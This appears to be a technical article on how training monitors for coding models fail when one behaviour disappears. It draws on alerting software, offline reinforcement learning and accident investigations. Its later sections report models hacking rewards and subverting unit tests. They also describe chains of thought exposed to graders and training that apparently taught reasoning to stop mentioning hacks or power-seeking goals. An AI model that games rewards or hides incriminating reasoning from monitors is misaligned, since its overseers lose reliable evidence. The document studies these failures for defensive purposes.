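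Volz points out that this matters more for alerts on low rates than for alerts on high rates, because a high rate can't occur without a series. The same holds for a monitor of the coding model. A rule that goes off when there are too many shortcuts needs no special handling, but one that goes off when there are too few general solutions can fail exactly when there are none.

Volz's preferred solution is to create every expected series at startup with a value of zero. If there are too many possible labels, an engineer can add a default to the query:

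`or up{job="my-job"} * 0`

Prometheus records `up` for every server it is trying to read, as 1 if the last attempt worked and 0 if it failed. Multiplying `up` by zero gives zero in both cases, so this default disappears only when the server drops off Prometheus's list. Grafana's guide to missing data suggests `OR on() vector(0)` when missing data is not a problem, and that returns zero even after the server has dropped off the list. A stricter default would return zero only while `up` equals 1. That zero would be close to a real measurement, because the server would have answered and reported no such events.

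A different approach is to raise an alert about the absence itself. Robust Perception, a company that advises on Prometheus, recommends a rule built on the function `absent()`:

`absent(up{job="myjob"})`

Prometheus's `absent()` function returns 1 if no series matches and nothing if one does, so an empty result can set off an alert. In Robust Perception's example, the alert goes off after ten minutes without a match. Engineers need one such rule per job, because Prometheus has no list of the series that ought to exist.

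Grafana offers a query that needs no list of expected series. It finds anything that reported in the past 24 hours but not in the past ten minutes. Once a series has been missing for more than a day, it no longer meets the first condition, so the alert clears even though the series hasn't returned. A developer who watches for lost behaviours has the same two options. A rule for "no general solution in the last 1,000 rollouts" works only if somebody thought of general solutions in advance. A comparison with recent rollouts works without a list of behaviours, but it stops reporting a loss once the behaviour's last appearance falls outside the comparison window.

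Grafana has four settings for a query that returns nothing at all, and each corresponds to one of the fallbacks above.

| Grafana setting | What happens | Corresponding fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No Data (default) | A separate alert reports the missing data | Abstain and hand over |
| Alerting | The existing alerts go off | Report maximum suspicion |
| Normal | The alerts switch to Normal | Report zero |
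| Keep Last State | The alerts stay as they were | Keep the last value |

The default is different when only some of the series disappear. Grafana's example is an alert for response times over two seconds in two regions. Response times reach three seconds in both regions and both alerts go off, but then the second region stops reporting. Its alert stays on for two more checks. Grafana then switches it to Normal, sends a "resolved" message and removes it from the screen. An engineer who overlooks the attached note will think the region has recovered. A coding monitor built this way would report a problem as resolved once the model took the shortcut on every attempt.

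### Keeping the last value

Grafana recommends Keep Last State for environments with regular, brief gaps in the data. The system has little time to change during a brief gap. When training removes a behaviour, though, the gap may never end, and losing the comparison is itself a sign that the policy has changed.

The fallback's accuracy can depend on whether the developer keeps the monitor's last reading or the missing behaviour's last score. Suppose the coding model wrote G half the time when the monitor could last compare both behaviours. Its average was 0.5, the same as the reference, so the reading was zero. The model then switches entirely to S, and the true difference becomes 0.40. A monitor that repeats its last reading will still report zero. If the developer has kept G's last score of 0.1, the monitor can use it in the formula and get 0.40. This works as long as G would still score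 0.1, which is doubtful for monitors such as SCL that depend on the current policy.

Some training methods similarly reuse stored outputs. In *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), the training program keeps correct answers from earlier in the run. If every new answer to a prompt is wrong, it replaces one of them with a saved correct answer to the same prompt, if there is one. The saved answer's reward doesn't go out of date, because a correct answer to a maths problem stays correct. But a suspicion score can go out of date, so a monitor that reuses one should report how old the score is.

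### Filling the gap with a prediction

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies for learning a new policy from data in which some actions never appear:

- Action restriction forbids every action that the logging policy never took.
- Reward extrapolation fills in a reward for the missing actions. This can be the lowest possible reward or a prediction from a regression model fitted to the observed rewards.
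- Policy restriction permits missing actions but limits the total probability that a policy may give them, with the mean importance weight as the check.

They ran experiments on a set of small labelled photographs (CIFAR10) and a set of credit-card transactions. They converted both into logs that show the reward only for the action taken, and removed more and more actions from the logs. Each result is an average over five runs.

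Action restriction did poorly and improved least with more data. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that the best action was often among the forbidden ones. Assuming the lowest reward usually worked better than action restriction but worse than regression. Policy restriction and a "doubly robust" estimator did well on both datasets. The doubly robust estimator corrects a regression model's predictions with the observed rewards. A missing action has no observed rewards, so the estimator relies on the prediction alone.

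When Sachdeva and colleagues gave the regression model fewer input features, every method that used its predictions became substantially worse, while policy restriction, which doesn't use them, was unaffected. They recommend policy restriction for this reason, and because its limit gives the developer direct control over the risk.

The limit still has to be chosen. With 81% of actions missing from the CIFAR10 logs, the best possible limit led to 85.2% accuracy. Setting the limit by assuming that missing actions earn the lowest reward led to 83.5%, while using the rarest actions still in the log as a stand-in for the missing ones led to 84.7%. These small differences suggest that rare behaviour can be a better guide to missing behaviour than a worst-case assumption.

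These results don't carry over directly to monitors. Sachdeva and colleagues measured how well the learned policies performed, and a policy can perform well while avoiding actions with unknown rewards. A monitor can't make its intended comparison if it leaves out G. Action restriction would drop G from the reference mixture and give a reading of zero, as the self-normalised estimate does. A regression model fitted only to rollouts of S will probably predict about 0.9 for G as well, with the same result. Policy restriction is more useful because it would reject the comparison, since half of the reference mixture's probability is on missing behaviour and any sensible limit would be lower than that.

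A policy in training can also exploit a predicted score. If the regression model predicts a low suspicion score for a kind of output it has never seen, training will push the policy toward that kind of output.

### Dropping the case

Medical researchers sometimes remove people from a study if the data contain no suitable comparison for them, which is called trimming. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from observational data, warns that trimming changes the quantity under study and limits the conclusions to the people who remain. *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes* makes the same point about removing people with extreme probabilities of inclusion.

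Suppose the coding model makes eight attempts at each of 100 problems. On 90 problems, all eight attempts are shortcuts, and on the other ten, four of the eight are, so 95% of all attempts are shortcuts. If the monitor drops every problem without a general solution, it will report 50%. If general solutions then disappear from five more problems, the true figure rises to 97.5%, but the monitor still reports 50%. Only the number of dropped problems, which rises from 90 to 95, shows the change.

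In training, dropping uniform groups can be reasonable because they contribute no reward signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. Adding this step on top of several other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42% to 50%.

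But the training data are no longer a fair sample of the prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter removes the hardest and easiest prompts and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes drawing more samples for hard prompts instead.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that the filter also changes the balance between passes and failures within a prompt. Suppose the model passes 5% of its attempts at a problem and makes eight attempts at a time. Only 30% of failed attempts have at least one pass among the other seven. The filter removes the other 70%, whose advantage was zero, so the average advantage of the remaining failures is 3.3 times as large. A passing attempt almost always has a failure in its group, so the average for passes hardly changes. Training on hard problems therefore puts more weight on avoiding sampled failures than on repeating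 the rare successes.

Sampling the same prompt until both outcomes appear avoids dropping it, but the cost grows quickly. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples as

1 ÷ [p × (1 − p)] − 1

where p is the probability of one of the two outcomes. This is 3 samples at a probability of 50%, 100 at 1%, and about 22,000 for a G that appears once in 22,000 rollouts. If the model can no longer write G at all, the sampling never ends, so a program that works this way needs a maximum and a fallback for when it reaches it.

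### Confining the policy to familiar behaviour

A developer can stop the policy from relying on unseen behaviour instead of guessing a score for it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes one such method, SPIBB, for improving an existing "baseline" policy from a fixed set of data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation in the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action.

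Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the data contain too few examples of C. The new policy has to keep C at 20%, but it can move the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a small grid world, repeating the experiment 100,000 times with new data. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data included only one or two examples of them. SPIBB almost always performed at least as well as the baseline, even in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep learning method performed worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved the average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved the worst 10% of runs.

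SPIBB can be too cautious. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning did better on average, and SPIBB needed larger datasets to match it. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than the baseline the new policy can be, but the limit is too loose to be of much use at the thresholds they chose. For the grid world with a threshold of 20, it allows a loss of more than 100 when the best possible score is 1. The evidence for SPIBB's safety in these tests is therefore experimental.

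A developer could try the same rule on kinds of program. If the starting model writes G half the time, training would have to return G to 50% whenever the monitor had too few recent examples of it, so the comparison could not disappear for long. But the rule would also protect S, so a model that had almost stopped taking shortcuts would have to resume them at the original rate.

Laroche and colleagues also describe a looser version that lets a policy make poorly known actions rarer but never more common. It outperformed the strict version in most of their tests but lacks the strict version's proof. In a monitor, its drawback is the opposite of the strict version's, because it lets the model drop shortcuts but would also let G disappear. Neither version was designed for a policy that keeps producing its own training data, so using either one in a monitor is speculative.

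### Reporting an interval

An interval shows how uncertain the monitor's estimate is, and Khan and colleagues' smoothness assumption can narrow that interval. A person can look at the interval and decide to run held-out tests, but a training program needs a single number.

Suppose training penalises the lower end. A policy that writes 99% S and 1% G has a reading of +0.39. If it stops writing general solutions altogether, the lower end is −0.05, so removing the comparison reduces its penalty.

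Penalising the upper end removes that incentive, because the reading would rise from +0.39 to +0.45. But it would also encourage honest policies to keep a few shortcuts. A policy that writes 99% G and 1% S has a reading of −0.39, and if it gave up that 1%, the upper end of its interval would be +0.05. The upper end is the safer choice when G is missing, but the developer then needs another source of scored shortcuts so that an honest model doesn't have to supply them.

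### Abstaining and handing over

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built abstention into the learning algorithm. The user provides a measure of undesirable behaviour and the highest acceptable probability, such as 5%, of exceeding a limit on it. The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate solution and the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. The split is necessary because the data used to choose a candidate would make it look better than it is. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

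Thomas and colleagues call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They tested one on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, trying to improve the rule for insulin doses without causing more low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the algorithm never switched to a rule that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm also found improvements with one to five months of simulated data, so its safety record was not simply the result of keeping the existing rule.

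A monitor could run a similar test before it reports anything. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that general solutions score below 0.5 on average. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, gives this upper bound for scores between 0 and 1:

average score + √[ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × number of general solutions)]

If the general solutions average 0.1, ten of them give a bound of 0.49 and pass the test, while nine give 0.51 and fail. With none, the monitor has no bound to calculate and should return "no comparison".

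Thomas and colleagues also allow approximate tests, such as Student's t-test, which need less data. These tests are risky for a monitor whose scores have become uniform. If three general solutions all score 0.1, the standard deviation is zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly 0.1.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), abstention works best when there is an existing system to go back to, and may not be an option when somebody has to make a new decision. An algorithm that always abstains also counts as Seldonian, so the designer has to give useful answers a higher value than abstentions.

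*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can give guarantees for the solution it returns but can't regulate one trained by another algorithm, which is what a monitor usually has to do. If the monitor abstains and training continues without a penalty, the policy gains as much as it would from a score of zero. Abstention protects against this only if it triggers an action, such as pausing the run or returning to the last saved model that passed the test.

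*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026), a conceptual paper about AI systems that run business operations, sets three conditions for giving such a system more independence: a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance, and a person or team responsible for escalation. For the coding model, the signal could be the number of general solutions in the last 1,000 rollouts, the action could be to pause training when that number reaches zero, and the responsible person could be a named engineer who then runs the held-out tests.

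### The cost of alarming every time

Raising an alarm for every missing comparison would prevent a potentially dangerous silence, but it could also produce thousands of alarms. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary GRPO run on maths problems, with groups of eight, in which 9,922 of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need 165 hours, and many of the groups would be uniform only because the model had solved an easy problem eight times.

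Grafana's guide gives similar reasons for its quieter treatment of missing series. In many systems, servers start and stop automatically to match demand, so alerting on each one that disappears would produce constant noise. Engineers who get too many alerts may mute them or stop reading them, and miss an important one. Grafana advises alerting on symptoms across a whole service unless an individual server is important in itself.

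Maximum suspicion can also harm the work that the monitor is meant to protect. DAPO's training program cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length. It originally penalised all these unfinished answers, even when the reasoning was sound but too long. Leaving them out of the training update raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. But if unfinished answers have no effect on training, a policy can avoid a penalty by never finishing. DAPO later added a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, and accuracy rose from 38% to 41%. A graded penalty like this discourages the policy from reaching the fallback without treating every case as the worst one.

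When there is nothing to compare, a developer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data on each problem. A model that writes G on a fifth of its attempts will, by chance, produce no G in 17% of groups of eight attempts. The chance that it produces no G across five such groups on the same problem is about 0.013%. Counting each problem separately also avoids the mistake of pooling easy and hard problems. Waiting delays the alarm, which can't go off until the model has attempted the problem 40 times.

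## Cases in which oversight stopped without an alarm

A fallback default is most dangerous when nobody knows it is in use. A silent lapse is a period when oversight is not working and its users get no warning. Accident investigators have reconstructed several such periods, some to the second, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed oversight failures in their own training runs. Some of these cases are true losses of a comparison, where the monitor kept running but lacked one of the things it compares. In others, the monitor had stopped altogether or was working from a false reading.

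### The stall warning on Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had been stalled for about three minutes, and the crew had not recognised the stall.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure this angle, called the angle of attack. The A330's stall warning sounds when the angle exceeds a threshold that varies with speed, so the monitor needs both a threshold and a valid reading.

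The vanes are reliable only if enough air flows past them. The computers therefore treated the angle readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The rule prevents false warnings, and an airliner in normal flight is never that slow. But without a valid angle, the computers had nothing to compare with the threshold, and by default they gave no warning.

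At 2:10:05 UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. By the end of that time the angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. At that angle the probes no longer faced the airflow, so the measured speeds dropped sharply and the warning stopped. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit within seconds of the warning stopping.

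About half a minute later, the copilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the stall warning sounded again. According to the BEA, for the rest of the flight, lowering the nose tended to bring the warning back and raising it tended to stop it. Every valid reading of the angle of attack during this time was at least 35 degrees, so the aircraft was deeply stalled whether or not the warning was sounding.

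A group-relative monitor for the coding model can be misleading in the same way. When a group goes from eight shortcuts to seven shortcuts and one general solution, the average penalty from a perfect monitor rises from 0 to 0.33, even though the model has improved.

The silence did not cause the stall, and the crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning. BEA suggests several reasons why they did not respond, including limited training with stall warnings and some brief early warnings that may have seemed false. After those 54 seconds, the warning sounded only intermittently for the final 2 minutes and 43 seconds. Investigators could establish this sequence only after the flight recorders were recovered from the ocean floor in 2011. BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low.

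Flight 447's computers truly lost the comparison, because the dangerous condition itself left them without a valid reading of what the aircraft was doing. They still had the threshold. In the coding example, the other side of the comparison is missing, since the monitor can read every shortcut but has no general solution to compare it with.

### The alarm processor at FirstEnergy

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

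FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that checked incoming measurements and raised an alarm when a line failed or a value went outside its limits. The software stalled shortly after 14:14. The measurements and limits still existed, but nothing was comparing them. This is therefore a case of a monitor that stopped running, which only resembles a monitor that has lost what it compares against.

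| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | First critical line loss (Harding–Chamberlin) |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | Second critical line loss (Hanna–Juniper) |
| 15:41 | Third critical line loss (Star–South Canton) |
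| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells computer staff that the system is not working properly |
| 16:05 | Loss of the Sammis–Star line, which sets off the wider collapse |

The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good order. At 15:19, a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called to confirm that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected earlier in the afternoon. The caller had independent evidence from equipment at the other end of the line, but FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem.

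The restart at 15:08 was another missed opportunity. Diagnostics indicated that every expected program was running, so the computer staff believed they had fixed the fault. They did not check with the operators whether alarms were arriving. Zhou and Tao's misplaced probe would also have passed a check that it was running, because it produced a number at every step.

The lapse lasted 88 minutes. No critical line failed during the first 51, so a test alarm in that time could have exposed the fault before it mattered, but there was no such test. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no procedure for keeping operators informed about the state of their monitoring tools, or for testing the tools properly after a repair. Operators learned of the trouble largely through phone calls from people outside the control room, about 24 minutes before the wider collapse began.

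Besides the alarm failure, the Task Force blamed overgrown trees near the lines, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its system's weaknesses, and inadequate support from the regional organisations that oversaw the grid. Working alarms would not have stopped the lines from touching the trees, but they would have given the operators more time to reduce demand.

### A false signal on the Washington Metro

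On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C. ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, and ambulances took 52 to hospital. The main account is *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Metrorail's designers had chosen to treat a missing signal as a train. They divided the track into blocks, each with its own electrical circuit. A transmitter sends a coded signal into the rails at one end of the block, and a receiver picks it up at the other. If the signal arrives, a relay closes and the block counts as vacant. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay opens and the block counts as occupied. A broken wire or failed transmitter also opens the relay,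 and the system then stops any train behind, which is inconvenient but safe.

The designers had planned for a missing signal, but the fault at Fort Totten produced a false one. Transistors in the transmitter module generated stray pulses that leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver. Because the pulses were synchronized with the real signal, the receiver responded as if the track were clear, and the relay stayed closed while a train was in the block.

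The train ahead, number 214, had been moving slowly because of congestion. Its six cars were each about 75 feet long, so the whole train could fit inside the faulty 738-foot block. The control system sends speed commands only to blocks that it registers as occupied. Train 214 therefore received none, and its permitted speed defaulted to zero. The train stopped, and its operator assumed it was too close to the one in front.

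The same false reading had the opposite effect on train 112, which was following under automatic control. Its permitted speed had dropped to zero at 4:56:41 p.m., but returned to 55 mph 39 seconds later because the block ahead appeared vacant. The collision cut power to the track 48 seconds later, at 4:58:08. Investigators found the emergency brake button on train 112 pressed, so its operator had probably seen the stationary train, but too late to stop.

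The control system calculated speed commands from the blocks' current state alone, so it could not detect that a train had entered a block and never come out. Software in the control centre did track trains from block to block, but if every sign of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train from the display without an alarm. Its designers had included this rule because faulty circuits created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week.

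Controllers also had an alarm for blocks that wrongly appeared vacant, but it went off about 3,000 times a week, or once every three and a half minutes. Another 5,000 alarms a week were for blocks that wrongly appeared occupied. Metrorail classed both as minor, and the software acknowledged and deleted them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. About 100 of the system's 3,000 or so circuits produced most of the alarms. Controllers had no practical way to identify the one block whose fault was about to matter.

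The lapse on this block lasted about five days. On 16 and 17 June, a crew had replaced one of the devices that connect the circuit to the rails. The NTSB found that the prescribed test, if done correctly on 17 June or the day after, would have shown that the circuit was failing to detect trains. In the test, a wire or small resistor is placed across the rails to imitate a train. After the accident, investigators tried it at three points in the block. The circuit missed the imitation train in the middle and detected it intermittently at the receiver end, but it did detect it at the transmitter end, so a crew that tested only there would have found no fault.

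The fault also depended on the transmitter's power. It stopped detection at 55%, the setting on the day of the accident, but not at 60% or at 30%, the setting before the repair, so an earlier test at 30% could not have revealed it.

Similar lapses had lasted much longer elsewhere. On another circuit near Fort Totten, crews replaced parts and recorded the circuit as "verified" several times from December 2007, but archived data show that it was still failing to detect trains after a further repair in September 2008. In 2005, two pairs of trains had nearly collided near Rosslyn station for the same reason, and archived data from that circuit showed the problem as far back as 1988, when the records begin. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, which runs Metrorail, responded with a better test, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 accident knew of it.

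The fault at Fort Totten was not unique. By the end of 2009, technicians had tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 in which stray pulses were reaching the receiver. Only eight of these had pulses strong enough to need correction.

This case only resembles a lost comparison, because the receiver still compared a signal with the required strength and pattern. That signal did not come from the rails. A closer parallel in coding is the word-frequency classifier that Jiang and colleagues used as a penalty. It kept scoring programs after the policy had changed its shortcuts so that they resembled legitimate code.

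### Chains of thought that graders could read

Developers use a model's chain of thought to find misbehaviour that its final answer may hide. OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests. During training, the agent had found two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments.

This kind of monitoring depends on hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, often another language model, that scores rollouts to determine the reward. If the grader can read the reasoning, training may reward the model for reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative therefore try to hide it, but in several training runs at Anthropic and OpenAI, graders could read it.

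| Models | Training exposed to a grader | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | About 8% of episodes | A technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | A separate, earlier error |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Some | Apparently, unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1.5% of rollouts | An accident |
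| GPT-5.4 Instant (OpenAI) | Some | An accident |

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects the Anthropic cases. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) Anthropic found and reported the small error in Opus 4.6's training, but the larger error, which affected the same model, went unnoticed for a long time and carried over into Mythos Preview. Staff saw no sign of a problem, so they had little reason to think that any grader was reading the reasoning.

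Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is 99.98%. At OpenAI's 1.5% the chance would be 78%, and at 0.01% it would be only about 1%. Recognising the error also depends on the checker knowing that reasoning should not be there, which Redwood suggests may not have been clear to everyone. Redwood describes its account of events inside Anthropic as speculation.

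Redwood also points out that Anthropic's safety case for these models did not depend much on monitoring their reasoning. The errors are therefore weaker evidence about how Anthropic handles the safeguards it depends on most.

OpenAI found its cases by building a system that automatically detects this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. This check is out-of-band because it examines what the graders received instead of how the model behaves, and a behavioural test could easily have missed the exposure.

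The exposure itself is a failure of process, but it could lead to the loss of a comparison. Suppose a monitor looks for reasoning in which the coding model admits that it will return 6 for every input. If a grader punishes such admissions, they may disappear while the shortcuts continue. The monitor's report would then be the same as for a model that writes only general solutions.

### What OpenAI's evidence cannot exclude

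OpenAI investigated whether accidentally grading its models' chains of thought during RL had made their reasoning less informative, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, although it identifies possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

OpenAI first tested whether access to the reasoning changed the graders' scores and found no measurable effect. It then looked at monitorability, a score of how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training.

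OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error, and the monitorability score was about the same. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it could compare that model only with earlier stages of the same run. A change in the score between stages might have many causes, and a steady score could result from two effects that cancel out.

Even a second run can reveal only the changes that the chosen score measures. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which the score would miss the damage. Suppose the model mentions in 0.1% of the exposed rollouts that it wants power for itself, and the grader lowers the reward each time. The model gradually learns to stop mentioning this goal, but its reasoning on ordinary tasks doesn't change. The monitorability score stays the same because the evaluation tasks don't depend on such rare remarks.

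If the reasoning affected the score in 0.1% of the 1.5% of rollouts that were exposed, the affected share would be 0.0015%, or 15 rollouts in a million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, which corresponds to 1% of the exposed rollouts. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share may be a lot of training. In a run of ten trillion tokens, which Redwood assumes for illustration, the affected rollouts would contain 1.5 billion tokens at the 1% rate. Redwood thinks this could be more training, on a more capable model, than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages a chain of thought.

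OpenAI's test of the graders isn't sensitive enough to rule out an effect of that size. A grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagree on 3% of rollouts, the test could miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

OpenAI's best reply is a set of experiments in which it deliberately trained models with graders that could read the models' reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the pressure did not change the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but is still unsure whether rare remarks about a model's goals would disappear more quickly than, say, a cautious tone, a question that more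 experiments could settle.

Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the exposure would otherwise have caused. It sees perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned to hide misaligned goals or similar warning signs. If they did, a monitor would probably still catch a model planning a harmful action, because the plan would usually appear in its reasoning. Researchers would be more likely to lose incidental remarks from which they could have learned about a model's goals before it acted on them.

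Readers will also find the evidence more or less reassuring depending on what they assume about the details OpenAI did not disclose. Redwood finds OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable if those details are favourable, and somewhat weaker if a reader ignores claims for which OpenAI gives no evidence. A reader who suspects that OpenAI published only favourable results would not find the conclusion convincing at all. Redwood had no specific reason to suspect this, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

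Later models can also inherit the problem. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model whose own graders never read its reasoning may still pick up habits from a model whose graders did. Fixing the grading error and repeating the training run does not remove an influence already in the starting data. Redwood thinks this inheritance, along with pressure on final answers that also affects the reasoning, may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

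### A measured loss at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning, and uses it to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could measure the effect because it had a comparable run from after it hid the reasoning from the grader. OpenAI has no such comparison for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

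The monitor in this case would be a count of hacking-related words, which fell by 61%. That fall was misleading, judging by a rough calculation from the other figures that Cheng quotes. If there were 100 hacks at first, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking is treated as a rise in their number, there were later 126. The unmentioned share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

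| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, openly mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth, and silent ones roughly quadrupled. Most of the 61% fall must therefore have come from fewer hacking-related words per hack, or from less discussion of hacking in rollouts without a hack. A monitor that checked each rollout for any admission of hacking would have done much better than a word count, since 64% of hacks still came with an admission at the end. Signs of hacking are only an approximate measure of hacks, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

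Training removed some of the open admissions that a monitor needs as examples for comparison, but enough remained for a careful reader to find. This was not a production run, so the rates may not apply to Gemini itself.

### Failures that depend on the danger

| Case | What the monitor needed | What silence seemed to mean | Length of the lapse | How people found it | Loss of a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
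| Air France 447 | A valid angle of attack | Possibly that the stall was over | Last 2 min 43 s, on and off | Flight recorders | Yes, of the current reading |
| 2003 blackout | Working alarm software | The grid was in good order | 88 minutes | Mostly phone calls | No, the monitor had stopped |
| Washington Metro | A signal that really came from the rails | The track was clear | About five days | The collision | No, the signal was false |
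| Anthropic and OpenAI | Graders that could not read the reasoning | Reasoning was free of training pressure | Parts of several training runs | At OpenAI, a scan of past runs | Not shown, but possible |
| Google | Open discussion of shortcuts | Fewer shortcuts | One small training run | A check of the solutions and a comparable run | Yes, partly |

The cases also differ in whether the danger itself caused the silence. FirstEnergy's software stalled while the grid was still fairly stable, and the lines began to fail within the hour only by chance. Any test alarm after 14:14 would have revealed the fault, whatever the state of the grid.

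Testing the stall warning on Air France 447 in normal conditions would not have revealed the problem. The warning had valid readings at ordinary flying speeds, and it sounded for 54 seconds before it first stopped. It failed only when the stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell too low for the readings to be valid. The Metro circuit also gave the correct result, "vacant", whenever its block was empty, so the fault could be exposed only by a train or by a wire laid across the rails in the right place.

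Monitors that compare a policy's own rollouts with each other belong in the same category as the stall warning. Such a monitor may separate shortcuts from general solutions almost perfectly when a group contains both. It fails when every rollout is a shortcut, with no general solution to compare against. A test that includes only mixed groups will never detect this failure.

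## Keeping a reference available and testing that the monitor works

A monitor for the coding model needs examples of both general solutions (G) and shortcuts (S). To keep both available, a developer can occasionally make the current model produce the missing behaviour, let a random share of refused cases through, keep an earlier model running, or plant known examples.

### How often a behaviour has to appear

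Suppose a policy writes G with probability p on each rollout, independently of the others. The chance that n rollouts contain no G is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, which means

n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p must be at least about 3 ÷ n. With 1,000 rollouts, the model has to write G about 0.3% of the time.

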